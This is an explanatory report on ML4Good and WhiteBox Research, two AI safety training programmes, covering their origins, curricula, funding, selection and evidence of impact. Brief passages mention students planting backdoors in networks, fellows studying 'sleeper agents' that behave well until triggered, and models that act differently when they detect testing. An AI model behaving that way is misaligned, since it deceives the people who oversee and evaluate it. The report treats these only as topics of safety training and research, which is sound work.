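# ML4Good and WhiteBox Research: AI safety training outside the US and UK hubs

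## What are ML4Good and WhiteBox Research, and how did they begin?

ML4Good, short for "Machine Learning for Good", is a non-profit that runs residential bootcamps for people who want to work on AI safety. The French association EffiSciences started it in 2022, and camps have since run elsewhere in Europe, in Latin America and in Asia. Around twenty people live and study together for eight days (ten in the early years), and teaching, accommodation and meals are free. WhiteBox Research is a much smaller non-profit in Manila. Its three founders set it up in August 2023 to train researchers in mechanistic interpretability, one branch of AI safety. Its main activity was a free, part-time, five-month fellowship.

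Both programmes borrowed from courses that others had built in Berkeley and London, and adapted them for students who mostly live far from either city.

### AI safety and its hubs

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and the practical work of preventing it. Much of this is technical. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is an international statement of what researchers should work on. It has one chapter on risk assessment, which includes testing systems and judging the chance that people lose control of them, and another on building systems that behave as specified. The other large part of AI safety is governance, which covers the laws, standards and company rules that set what developers may do. "Alignment", a word in the names of several programmes below, is the narrower technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue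 the aims its developers or users intend.

Mechanistic interpretability is research on the technical side that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts. That behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts step by step until the network's outputs are good. Because nobody writes these numbers by hand, developers can inspect every one and still not know why the network gave a particular answer. A researcher might look for the units that respond to a certain kind of word, switch them off, and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

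In this report, a hub is a city region where AI safety employers, mentors and funders cluster. The main ones are the San Francisco Bay Area and London. In AI safety, "field-building" means work meant to bring more people, skills and institutions into the field, as distinct from doing the research itself. The hubs have produced the best-known field-building courses.

One of these was the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which the research organisation Redwood Research ran in Berkeley. ML4Good modelled its first technical curriculum on MLAB. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a London course in machine-learning engineering for AI safety. Its exercises are public, so other groups can teach from them outside London. For instance, AI Safety Montréal's free course, *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, takes students through the ARENA materials on fourteen Saturdays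 between November 2026 and March 2027.

MATS, a selective research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley, comes later in a career and pairs junior researchers with established mentors. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a survey of former fellows, puts a cohort at about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS is the obvious next application for many people who finish a bootcamp. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*, a participant's account, mentions that many of those at the camp later applied to MATS or similar programmes.

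### How ML4Good began

EffiSciences began in January 2022. It aimed to direct French scientific research towards a few large problems, and chose AI safety, biological risks and climate change. By mid-2023 it had about twenty volunteers and four employees.

In its first year, the AI safety unit tried most of the things a student organisation can try. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet published the results in 2023 and were unusually frank about what had failed. Introductory talks reached 250 students, of whom about ten stayed in touch. About 150 students attended two hackathons, in which teams competed to make models perform well on unfamiliar data. Three of them became highly involved in AI safety, and the organisers thought the roughly €12,000 they had spent was too much for that result. Forty students took an accredited course at three leading universities, and five wanted further training. Four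 self-study groups of five people each did badly. The remote groups struggled to schedule meetings and soon stopped having them. Members could ask for help but didn't.

The bootcamp looked far better than the hackathons. EffiSciences counted 16 of the 36 participants from two camps as highly involved afterwards, or 44%, compared with 2% for the hackathons.

Some of this gap must come from differences in who attended. A student who gives up ten days to study in a rented countryside lodge is already more committed than one who drops in on a talk, and EffiSciences even saw its one-day training events as a filter for the camps. EffiSciences also counted the results itself. Still, the difference mattered to an organisation deciding how to spend its money, and ML4Good kept the bootcamp because it seemed the cheapest way to get people to commit to the field full time.

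Dana and colleagues concluded from the same experience that most of the benefit came from getting people started, by convincing them that they could do useful work within two years, and that teaching them a lot of machine learning mattered less. So they cut the MLAB material to ten days and left further study to later hackathons and groups.

A ten-day camp with ready-made teaching notebooks is also easy to copy. Lausanne AI Alignment, a group that grew out of the first French camp, ran one in Switzerland in February 2023 with help from EffiSciences. Yannick Mühlhäuser, Evander Hammer and Nia Gardner worked with EffiSciences on a German version. EffiSciences offered teachers, notebooks and logistical advice to anyone who wanted to run a camp, and said it hoped to reach Italy and India. By 2025, ML4Good's countries included Italy but not India.

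At first the organisers handled each camp as a separate project. ML4Good later became a full-time organisation, and by the first half of 2025 it had two full-time staff, who hired everyone else, including teachers and teaching assistants, on contract. It planned twelve camps for that year. ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* invited applications for a July 2025 camp that required no technical knowledge, and ML4Good has since offered a technical track and a governance and strategy track.

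### Where the camps have taken place

ML4Good's first camps outside Europe were in Latin America. It already listed Brazil among its countries when it advertised an April 2025 camp in Colombia with the local group AI Safety Colombia. A camp in Singapore followed that September. *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* (2025) is an account by one of the 14 participants, who believed the camp was ML4Good's first in Asia. The participants came from Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, China and Japan, and Valerie Pang of the Singapore AI Safety Hub coordinated the event.

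ML4Good announced spring 2026 camps in Western and Central Europe, South Africa and Canada. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Spring '26 bootcamps*, a listing on a jobs and courses site, named AI Safety South Africa as a partner. A participant's account, *Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May*, confirms that the governance camp in France took place. For autumn 2026, ML4Good (2026) published dates for one camp in the UK and three in France, and said the date of an East Asian camp would follow. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Safety Bootcamp* gives the location of that camp as Hong Kong.

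An announcement is weaker evidence than a participant's report, and for several of the newer locations an announcement is all there is.

| Location outside Europe | Date | Did the camp take place? |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Before spring 2025 | Yes, by ML4Good's own list of countries |
| Colombia | 11–21 April 2025 | Probably; ML4Good later listed the country |
| Singapore | 20–28 September 2025 | Yes, by a participant's account |
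| South Africa | 17–25 April 2026 | Announced; unconfirmed |
| Canada | 1–9 June 2026 | Announced; unconfirmed |
| Hong Kong | Autumn 2026 | Announced; unconfirmed |

Describing ML4Good as a programme on five continents relies on published plans for camps in Africa and North America. Those camps are unconfirmed, though there is no particular reason to think they fell through.

ML4Good has also worked for years in the UK, one of the hubs. It advertised a UK camp for August and September 2024, and the autumn 2026 listing placed another in southeast England, within easy reach of London. *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) describes its most recent confirmed activity, a five-day seminar that ML4Good and the company EquiStamp ran in East Sussex in September 2026 for 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals.

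Where a camp's students live matters more than where it is held. ML4Good explains in its application form, *Autumn '26 Re-application*, that each camp should serve its own world region to reduce travel and build local connections, and that the European and UK camps take people from all over Europe. A camp in Sussex could therefore include a student from Warsaw, who comes from outside the hubs, as well as a Londoner, who doesn't.

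### Who paid for ML4Good

The known grants for the camps came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In the early years it paid local organisers. It supported Effective Altruism Germany in June 2023, and its *Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp 2024* records a second grant to the group, of €53,000, for a camp. Open Philanthropy also gave Dandelion Labs £82,300 for two UK camps.

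In January 2025, Open Philanthropy made a grant to ML4Good itself of £114,504 (about $140,000), according to the grant page, *ML4Good* (2025). Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists a later grant to ML4Good of £709,496 (about $955,000) over two years. A figure of £824,000 is also in circulation for the January grant, and it equals the sum of the two.

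The higher total is correct, but it combines a small grant with a much larger later one. The total is a round number, which suggests that the funder fixed an overall budget and subtracted the first grant to set the second, though this is a guess.

Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, which reproduces the funder's text, records an Open Philanthropy grant of £845,790 to ARENA in January 2025. ARENA, a single London course, received slightly more than ML4Good's two grants combined, although the awards may cover different periods.

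### WhiteBox Research

WhiteBox began in 2023 as a proposal on Manifund, a website where people publish funding requests and donors discuss them publicly. The applicants were Clark Urzo, Brian Tan and Kriz Tahimic, who all lived in Metro Manila. Urzo was a part-time independent alignment researcher who had attended MATS workshops online. Tan had co-founded Effective Altruism Philippines, a local branch of the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and worked supporting similar groups abroad. Tahimic was a fourth-year computer science student writing a thesis on interpretability. None of them had run a programme like this. Callum McDougall, a co-founder of ARENA, agreed to advise them.

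WhiteBox Research asked for $73,460 to pay the equivalent of 1.9 full-time staff for nine months. It planned an eight-week course for 10 to 15 people, followed by attempts on the "200 concrete open problems" in mechanistic interpretability, a list of small unsolved questions that Neel Nanda, a researcher in the field, had collected for newcomers.

WhiteBox's founders picked interpretability partly because beginners can quickly find out whether an idea works. They also thought that existing programmes, including ML4Good, covered too many topics to build deep expertise in any of them. In the long term, they hoped for an alignment hub in Southeast Asia that would complement London and the Bay Area.

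Their first funding was much less than they had asked for. Renan Araujo, who had a budget to distribute through Manifund, gave $12,000, and four small donations brought the total to $12,420. In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker for work on risks to humanity's future, approved $61,460, which made a first cohort possible.

By then the eight-week course had grown into a five-month fellowship. The first cohort of 13 started in February 2024, did two months of training and three of guided research, and finished at the end of August. Kyle Reynoso joined as a part-time teaching assistant in February and took on more of the work when Tahimic left that spring.

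WhiteBox Research took longer to fund its second cohort. It sought $136,240 in mid-2024, and fourteen Manifund donations, the largest of them $575, brought in $2,005. In September 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund approved $93,200, which Tan described as enough for the cheaper version of the plan, and the second cohort went ahead. The four sums raised come to about $169,000. The figures for the two large grants come from WhiteBox's own reports, which also mention a second Long-Term Future Fund grant towards the first cohort without giving its size, so the total may be somewhat higher. ML4Good's two grants from 2025 were worth more than six times the known total.

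Besides the fellowship, WhiteBox opened an online community to both fellows and rejected applicants. Its October talk, advertised as *Reflections on AI safety and governance research*, had 36 attendees.

It is unclear what has happened to WhiteBox Research since mid-2025. The founders had planned to open a third round to applicants from all of Southeast Asia, probably as a full-time course of one or two months starting around June 2025, but there is no public sign that it took place. Tan closed both Manifund projects with final reports in 2025, after the second cohort had begun. The last datable public record is a donation page that was online in August 2025, where WhiteBox presented itself as an active organization training researchers "in Asia" under the legal umbrella of a Texas charity. There is no public record of WhiteBox announcing its closure, but after more than a year without a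 visible cohort or a new grant, it isn't safe to assume that it is still running.

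## What do the programmes teach, and whom do they select?

ML4Good surveys AI safety in about a week and selects participants mostly on motivation. WhiteBox taught a single research area to a small group of people in their late teens and twenties, on Saturdays over five months. ML4Good's first course taught the basics that both programmes rely on.

### The original ML4Good course

An early French flyer, EffiSciences' *ML for Good*, has a day-by-day plan. Applicants needed some coding experience and at least a year of higher education that included mathematics.

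On the first day, students learned PyTorch, a software library for building and training neural networks, and by the afternoon were using it to build ResNet, a network that recognises images. On the second day, they wrote three versions of the training procedure, which adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its error. The versions differ in how they set the size of the adjustments. Students then learned to make networks fail, by making small changes to an image that cause a wrong answer and by planting a hidden trigger, or backdoor.

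On day three, the hardest day, students built from scratch GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a part called an MLP, which works on each token's list separately. At the end, the model turns the last list into a score for every possible next token.

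Students spent a day on experiments with language models and the next on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. The reinforcement learning day also had the only free afternoon in the plan. Day six covered interpretability. In one exercise, the "logit lens", students convert the model's internal numbers partway through the layers into next-token scores, as if the model had stopped there, to see at what depth a prediction forms. In another, "probing", they train a small classifier on a network's internal numbers to test whether those numbers contain a particular piece of information.

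The camp was mainly a deep learning course for people who cared about AI safety. Students first spent a full day on AI safety on day seven, when they reviewed the literature and discussed rival research approaches. They spent the last two days choosing and carrying out a project. Some of the safety material came earlier. Dana and colleagues describe about seven hours of technical sessions a day at the start of a camp, with evenings for talks and a summary of an introductory alignment course.

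### Less code, more governance

By 2024 ML4Good was giving more time to non-technical subjects. *Reflections on ML4Good*, a participant's account of that year's German camp, says students spent about half their time on subjects such as forecasting and governance, mostly in discussion groups. They still had to implement GPT-2. ML4Good now took its technical exercises from ARENA, then cut them down and simplified them. The advertised programme for its April 2025 camp in Colombia included model evaluations (tests of what an AI system can and will do), corporate and international governance, and a two-and-a-half-day project.

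Carolina Oliveira, then on ML4Good's staff, told the interviewer Gergő Gaspar in 2025 that ML4Good had added content to help participants make informed choices about what to work on, as well as to build their technical skills. This fits EffiSciences' earlier view of the camps as mainly a way to get people started.

The governance and strategy track, which began that July, took this further. Oliveira expected about 40% of its material to come from the technical course. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May*, a participant's account of the May 2026 camp, describes learning how developers train a language model, how AI agents use tools, and why evaluations are less reliable when a model can tell it is being tested. The group also studied the EU's AI Act, new state laws in California and New York, and the control of computing power as a policy tool. The last day and a half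 was set aside for a project. The participant used the time to work on fellowship applications and start the report, which are the kind of next steps ML4Good wants people to take.

ML4Good has used the AI Safety Atlas, an open-source textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). Participants in the September 2025 Singapore camp had to read the first three chapters beforehand, and *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* says the organisers seemed to have built the course around those chapters. CeSIA also lists ML4Good's first Canadian camp, announced for June 2026, among completed courses that used the Atlas, which is good evidence that the camp took place.

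It is unclear whether ML4Good has changed its coding exercises now that AI tools write so much code. Oliveira said in 2025 that the technical track still involved a lot of coding. Later camps have taught students about AI agents, but that is different from letting an agent do the exercises. There is a decent case for keeping the exercises as they are, because students write a copy of GPT-2 to learn how it works, and they would miss most of that if they asked a model for the code. The case is weaker for exercises meant mainly to build fluency in PyTorch.

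### From students to professionals

The first camps were mostly for students. Oliveira gave two reasons for recruiting more people with work experience. ML4Good's board thought advanced AI might arrive soon, and wanted participants who could contribute right away instead of doing several more fellowships first. Experienced people are also easier to place in jobs outside academia. By spring 2026, ML4Good was "especially excited" about professionals, at any stage of their careers, who could contribute in the near term.

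Cutting the camps from ten days to eight probably makes it easier for employees to attend. The French technical camp for autumn 2026 was planned to run from a Saturday to the Sunday of the following week, so an employee would need only five days of leave, compared with about seven for a ten-day camp.

The European Seminar on Frontier AI and Law, held in East Sussex in September 2026, went furthest in this direction. Its participants came from 12 jurisdictions and already handled legal, compliance or risk work inside organisations, but had little or no previous contact with AI safety events. They studied how a frontier AI system is developed, from training and evaluations to agents and safeguards, and related each stage to their own work, such as buying AI products and assessing vendors' safety claims. Hernandez, who co-led the seminar, argues that such people can change company practice through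 tighter contracts and closer scrutiny of suppliers.

The seminar tried to make people more useful in the jobs they already had, whereas an ordinary ML4Good camp tries to move people into AI safety. It also partly addressed a problem that Oliveira had described a year earlier, which was that ML4Good found it hard to reach motivated people outside its existing circles.

### What the camps are like

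A typical day at the UK camp of March 2024 ran from nine in the morning until nine at night, according to *Experience report ML4Good AI safety bootcamp* by Kieron Kretschmar, who attended. It began with a lecture, followed by coding exercises until noon and a workshop until lunch. In the afternoon, participants worked in small groups until half past six, and after dinner they presented their results. The teachers kept their own opinions out of the discussions. Kretschmar already knew much of the technical material, so the teachers suggested using the technical sessions to write critiques of papers instead. The German camp of 2024 had five teaching assistants for 25 participants, according to *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*.

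Nearly everyone who published an account enjoyed themselves, but someone who hated a free camp might not bother to write about it, so the complaints are more informative than the praise. Kretschmar found the late sessions less productive. *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, by another participant in the same camp, makes more serious criticisms. The preparatory reading was too long and scattered for most people to finish. Interpretability took up much of the syllabus, even though the teachers didn't think it was the best route for most technical people. Many participants, perhaps most, struggled emotionally during the ten days, often because they felt they didn't belong. The organisers agreed that all of this needed work, and a reader who attended the French camp in 2025 commented that they had since improved some of it.

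Participants disagree about the technical content. One participant, who wrote *Reflections on ML4Good*, repeatedly asked for more of it on the daily feedback forms. A participant at Lyon, a project manager with no machine learning background, could not follow some of the deeper material. ML4Good deliberately mixes students, engineers, lawyers and policy people, so no single level will suit everyone. Neither participant thought a camp could turn anyone into a researcher.

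### WhiteBox's Saturdays

WhiteBox asked fellows for 10 to 15 hours a week, most of them in one eight-hour session in Manila each Saturday. It paid about $178 to each fellow who finished (WhiteBox Research, 2024). Fellows who did well in the training phase, called the Trials, moved on to the research phase, called the Proving Ground.

The founders built the training on two ideas from education research. In a flipped classroom, students study the material before class and use class time for exercises. In mastery learning, they move to the next unit only after showing they understand the current one. The founders also flipped the classroom for a practical reason, which was that they only had to prepare the material once and could then spend their time helping people with exercises.

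Both methods depend on quick feedback. WhiteBox's first cohort submitted its work through GitHub Classroom and nbgrader, which are used to distribute and mark programming exercises. WhiteBox planned to automate more of the checking for the second cohort.

WhiteBox chose promising beginners, so it had to teach more of the prerequisites than ARENA does, and its specialised course spent much of the first half on general preparation. In March 2024 WhiteBox warned that the fellows might not get far into interpretability until the research phase in June.

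For the research phase, WhiteBox found three outside mentors and asked each to meet one or two fellows online for about 45 minutes a week. Ten of the 13 fellows reached this phase. Six each took a problem from Neel Nanda's list of concrete open problems, two worked on tests of AI systems' hacking abilities at the research group Apart Research, and a pair studied "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger sets them off. WhiteBox used the listed problems to give beginners practice and didn't claim that they were vital to AI safety.

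### A worked example: the "an" neuron

WhiteBox counted a fellow's work on an open problem as "substantial progress" only if it was at least as rigorous as *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (2023), by Joseph Miller and Clement Neo. Neo was one of WhiteBox's three mentors.

Miller and Neo wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The right choice depends on the next word, which the model hasn't written yet.

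1. They wrote a short text in which someone picks a pear from a pear tree, then climbs an apple tree and picks something. The larger version of GPT-2 that they used continued with "an". When they changed the apple tree to a lemon tree, it continued with "a".
2. They ran the apple text and saved the numbers that each part of the model computed.
3. They ran the lemon text again, but this time replaced the output of one part with the saved output from the apple run. If the model now leaned towards "an", that part mattered to the choice. Researchers call this activation patching. Among the later layers, the MLP of layer 31 stood out.
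4. An MLP consists of thousands of small units called neurons, so they repeated the test on that layer one neuron at a time. Neuron 892 had a much larger effect than the others.

They then checked the result against the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, w, multiplied by its activation, a, to the current token's list. The model scores "an" by comparing the final list with another fixed list, u. If we ignore the later layers and a final rescaling step, the neuron therefore adds about a × (w · u) to the score for "an". Here w · u is the sum of the products of matching entries in w and u. For neuron 892 and "an", it was unusually large. Miller and Neo also ran the model on ordinary text and found that the neuron's activation rose and fell with the model's tendency to predict "an".

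This is strong evidence that the neuron pushes the model towards "an". It doesn't explain how GPT-2's earlier layers predict that a word like "apple" is coming. Miller and Neo said they had no full answer to their original question.

WhiteBox's fellows took up the method in a two-day hackathon near the end of the Trials, after less than three months of Saturdays. The winning group first replicated the "an" result, then used the same techniques to look for the structures that predict "has" or "have". Many people learn research this way, by replicating a known result and then changing one thing. The new problem was a sensible choice for beginners because one can write pairs of texts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and patch one run into the other as before. It is also a little easier in one respect, since the subject usually comes before the verb and the information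 the model needs is therefore already in the text.

### Who gets in

ML4Good typically gets 130 to 150 applications for a camp. It interviews about 40 people and accepts 20, or roughly 13–15% of applicants. The interviews last about 15 minutes, and the interviewers care more about a candidate's motivation and plans than about technical background.

ML4Good used to select people by a written application form alone. It added interviews because language models had made the forms harder to judge, especially because applicants can use a model to fake enthusiasm. In 2026 ML4Good told applicants that it would reject anything written by AI and would accept bullet points. It also looks for people who have already taken a first step, such as an introductory course or a local discussion group. The original flyer asked for coding and mathematics but no previous contact with AI safety.

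WhiteBox's first cohort accepted 13 of 53 applicants, or about 25%. Its selection relied much more on testing. In the first stage, applicants solved Bongard problems, which require finding the rule that separates two sets of pictures, and wrote essays about two articles on alignment. The second stage was a set of coding problems that were tricky even with GPT-4's help, and the third was a free-form interview. Those accepted were aged 18 to 26, with an average age of 21, and included a silver medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics.

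The founders said in their 2023 proposal that they would filter for motivation first and ability second. The tests seem to do the reverse, although requiring people to give up five months of Saturdays also selects for motivation. WhiteBox's higher acceptance rate doesn't mean it is easier to get into, because its applicants had to be able to get to Manila every week, whereas an ML4Good camp draws on a whole world region. The coding stage would also be hard to repeat today, since few short programming problems are still too difficult for the best AI models.

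### How they compare with ARENA

ARENA runs for four or five weeks, depending on whether participants take the optional first week on neural network fundamentals. In the May and June 2026 round, the other four weeks covered transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, language model evaluations, and a final project, with a week for each. ML4Good's technical track covers most of these subjects in days.

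| | ML4Good, technical track | WhiteBox, first cohort | ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 days, residential | 5 months, part time | 4–5 weeks, full time |
| Approximate hours | 70, plus 10–20 of preparation | 240–360 | 160–200 |
| Starting level | Some technical background, first contact with AI safety | Talented beginners | Higher than WhiteBox's |
| Content | Broad, including governance | Prerequisites, then mostly interpretability research | Machine learning engineering for safety |
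| Main purpose | Help people choose and commit to a next step | Produce junior researchers | Prepare people for technical safety work |

The hours are estimates, assuming seven full days on the 2024 timetable for ML4Good, 24 weeks at the stated workload for WhiteBox, and a 40-hour week for ARENA. By these estimates, a fellow who finished WhiteBox had put in more hours than an ARENA participant, though over half a year and from a lower starting point. Oliveira accepted Gaspar's description of ML4Good and ARENA as second cousins, which seems about right. ARENA is the better choice of the two for a competent programmer who already knows they want to do technical research.

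### Broad or narrow?

In 2023, WhiteBox's founders hoped that specialising would allow greater depth and give better value for money than larger, broader programmes. They knew of only one earlier programme specialising in interpretability, at Redwood Research. They also called the problems on Nanda's list "highly neglected".

Gaurav Yadav, who had spent over a year organising community groups, commented on the proposal and doubted this. He put 60% on interpretability already being slightly saturated, and suspected that short research sprints were a poor way to learn. Clark Urzo, WhiteBox's co-founder, wrote most of the reply and answered the second point well. He explained that the aim was to find mistakes and dead ends quickly, by breaking a question into pieces small enough to finish in one sitting. The reply didn't address saturation. The two claims are compatible, since a crowded field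 can still have a list of small problems that nobody has got round to. But that doesn't help graduates much, because they compete for jobs and fellowships with everyone in the field, including those who never looked at the list.

Students did want interpretability teaching. Some participants in an earlier round told ARENA that its interpretability material deserved two weeks instead of one. But this popularity may be part of the problem if it draws more students into interpretability than the field needs. By mid-2024 WhiteBox had also noted the high demand for work on evaluations and said it might train some fellows in that area the following year.

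The better argument for WhiteBox's approach is that its fellows had time to pick a question, get stuck, and talk to a mentor about it the following week, which nobody can do in an eight-day camp. A course on evaluations could have offered the same practice, although the quick feedback that had attracted the founders to interpretability does suit beginners. The risk is that a 21-year-old mistakes the first research area they are taught for the one that suits them best, and ML4Good's broader course is better in this respect. Both of the UK participants from 2024 arrived thinking of themselves as technical people and left much more interested in governance.

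## What happened to the participants, and how good is the evidence?

ML4Good and WhiteBox have both reported what their participants did next. Both relied on their own counts, and it is hard to tell how many of those outcomes would have happened without the programmes.

### ML4Good's alumni

In 2026, ML4Good published an impact assessment it had written for a funding application. The release came after an outside audit criticised similar programmes for publishing so little. ML4Good surveyed its alumni, published the response rate, and tried to estimate results for those who hadn't replied. It also gave a "fully loaded" cost per outcome, which includes overheads as well as the direct costs of a camp.

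Alumni who don't reply to a survey can change the result a lot. Suppose 50 out of 100 alumni reply and 20 of them work in AI safety. An organiser who reports that 40% of alumni work in the field is assuming the same rate among the other 50. If those 50 were half as likely to work in it, the true figure would be 30%, and if none of them did, it would be 20%. People with good news are probably more likely to reply. ML4Good asks participants to agree to complete follow-up surveys, according to Gaspar's interview with Oliveira, which should raise the response rate. MATS got replies from 46% of the alumni it surveyed.

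ML4Good chose its outcome measures before it sent the survey, so it couldn't pick the most flattering one after reading the answers. But it didn't choose them before the camps ran, and staff who stay in touch with alumni will already have had some idea of who was doing well.

When recruiting for its spring 2026 camps, ML4Good also listed places where alumni had gone, including the UK AI Safety Institute, the European Commission and MATS, but gave no numbers. CeSIA says ML4Good reaches 250 students a year. With that many participants, a few impressive destinations would be unsurprising even if the camps had very little effect.

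### The 2023 estimate

EffiSciences' figures from 2023 are a poor guide to ML4Good today, but they are simple enough to check by hand. EffiSciences counted 16 of the 36 participants in its two camps as highly involved, and estimated that the camps had added 7.4 full-time equivalents (FTE) to AI safety. One FTE is one person's full working time. At about €900 per participant, the two camps cost roughly €32,400, or €4,400 per FTE.

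The 7.4 FTE estimate is meant to be counterfactual, leaving out work that participants would have done anyway. It comes to a little under half an FTE for each highly involved person, so EffiSciences claimed only partial credit for their work. But the estimate relies on the judgement of the organisers, who hoped to run more camps, about what 36 people would otherwise have done. It also depends on people staying involved, and most early participants were students, whose AI safety careers were still mostly plans.

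In AI Safety Camp, an older programme, small teams work on research projects over several months. Holton and Yagudin estimated in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* that 5–10% of its participants plausibly become researchers through it. By comparison, EffiSciences' estimate for its ten-day camp works out at 21 FTE per 100 participants. The two measures differ, since an FTE can include governance or organising work, and EffiSciences may have chosen its participants unusually well. Still, the size of the gap suggests that EffiSciences' estimate was generous.

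Even if it is very generous, the camps would not be expensive. If they led to only one extra person working full-time on AI safety, the cost was €32,400 for that person. A commenter on the AI Safety Camp assessment used a similar figure of about $30,000 per new researcher. The participants' time might be worth more than the money spent. Thirty-six people spending ten days each is 360 days, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

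Camps have since become more expensive. Oliveira told Gaspar that the average camp cost about €30,000, mostly for staff, or €1,500 each for 20 participants. Some of the increase may be because ML4Good now pays for work that volunteers used to do. There is no good reason to assume that the 2023 rate of extra FTEs per participant has held, because ML4Good now recruits in many more countries and takes more people who already have careers. If it had held, an extra FTE would cost about €7,300, and 250 participants a year would add about 50 full-time people to the field, a remarkable result for an organisation with two full-time staff.

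### WhiteBox's first cohort

Ten of the 13 fellows in WhiteBox's first cohort rated how likely they were to recommend the fellowship, with an average of 9.5 out of 10. Even if the other three had each answered 5, the average would have been about 8.5, so the fellows clearly liked it. Fellows also won prizes at hackathons and were invited to Apart Lab, where Apart Research helps hackathon teams develop their projects further. The invitations are better evidence than the ratings because people outside WhiteBox decided whom to invite.

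WhiteBox's aims became more modest and more precise as the work went on. Its 2023 proposal aimed to produce three serious researchers. In 2024, Tan published three goals for the first cohort:

- fellows would solve, or make substantial progress on, a handful of open interpretability problems by the end of September
- at least one fellow would get into a full-time AI safety research fellowship, such as MATS, by the end of the year, and would not have got in without WhiteBox
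- at least four fellows would be spending ten hours a week or more on alignment study or interpretability projects by the end of the year.

Four people at ten hours a week make one FTE, and much of that time could be study. WhiteBox would therefore have met its 2024 goals with far less than three working researchers. The goals were probably realistic for such young fellows, most of whom would need more training. They were also easier to check, except for the requirement that the fellow wouldn't have got in without WhiteBox.

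WhiteBox published its own probabilities of meeting each of its three goals, which were 54%, 75% and 79%. If the goals were independent, it had about a 32% chance of meeting all three and a 2% chance of missing all three. They weren't independent, since a strong cohort would do better on everything, so both chances were somewhat higher. WhiteBox deserves credit for publishing forecasts that could embarrass it, which few small non-profits do.

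Tan's final reports on Manifund give the spending and link to a separate retrospective on the first cohort, which also covers the second cohort's progress up to early 2025. The reports themselves don't show whether the forecasts came true, but this doesn't mean that WhiteBox missed its goals.

WhiteBox's first cohort had about $73,900 in known funding, or $5,700 for each fellow admitted, and the true figure is higher because the size of one grant is unknown. That is several times ML4Good's cost per participant, but the two programs' hourly costs are close. WhiteBox spent at least $16–24 per fellow per hour, if fellows worked the stated hours, and ML4Good spends about €21, which includes accommodation and meals. If WhiteBox had produced the three serious researchers it first hoped for, each would have cost at least $24,600.

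### Would it have happened anyway?

A programme's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For a training programme that places people in jobs, this depends on whether the participants would have entered the field anyway and whether the employers would have found someone just as good.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose 20 people attend a camp and 10 of them later get jobs in AI safety, so the organiser can truthfully advertise a 50% placement rate. If 6 of them would have got such jobs without the camp, the camp moved 4 people into the field. If the employer would otherwise have filled each of those 4 jobs with someone three-quarters as good, the field has gained a quarter of a good worker per job, or one worker in total.

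This arithmetic has exceptions. A graduate who starts an organisation isn't taking anyone's job and may create several. Even if an employer would have found the same person eventually, it may save time by using a selective programme as a filter.

ML4Good's effect on participants' careers is especially hard to isolate because it selects people who are motivated and have taken first steps, which are good signs that they will enter AI safety with or without a camp. MATS has a similar problem. In its alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined would often have found another way into the field. Holton and Yagudin made the same point about AI Safety Camp, whose participants were already interested in the subject.

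The usual way to estimate a programme's effect is to ask its alumni. MATS found that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But respondents could answer "possibly" without much confidence that the programme mattered, and people are bad at imagining what they would have done otherwise. Gratitude may also bias their answers, especially if the programme was free or paid them.

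Employers are better placed to answer the second part. A programme could take a few minutes to ask a hiring manager who else was on the final shortlist and what the organisation would have done if the graduate hadn't applied. The answer also depends heavily on whether the field is short of junior people, which is a separate question.

Coefficient Giving judged career programmes in several countries, including France, by how many high-impact career transitions they could produce for their budget. This is a sensible criterion, but it gives programmes a reason to count generously unless they all count in the same way. Coefficient Giving noticed that applicants tracked their results in very different ways, and was considering an internal project on clearer standards.

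### What an audit of 17 programmes found

The audit that prompted ML4Good to publish appeared in 2026 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. It covered 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA and AI Safety Camp, but not ML4Good or WhiteBox. The evaluation specialist who wrote it was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes.

None of the 17 had published results for any comparison group, such as rejected applicants, matched outsiders or people assigned at random. None had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two published caveats alongside their headline figure, and one gave a fully loaded cost per outcome.

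ML4Good says its assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats, so it does better than most of the 17 on these criteria. It shares their main weakness, the lack of a comparison group. ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

The auditor acknowledged that the programmes were small and busy, and that few of the people running them had any training in evaluation. A MATS leader replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results. The investigation may well have helped Coefficient Giving make good grants, but applicants, other donors and rival programmes can't see the results.

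### Comparing the nearly accepted with the nearly rejected

The auditor proposed comparing participants with rejected applicants. Selective programmes already score their applicants, and people just above and just below the cut-off are likely to be very similar.

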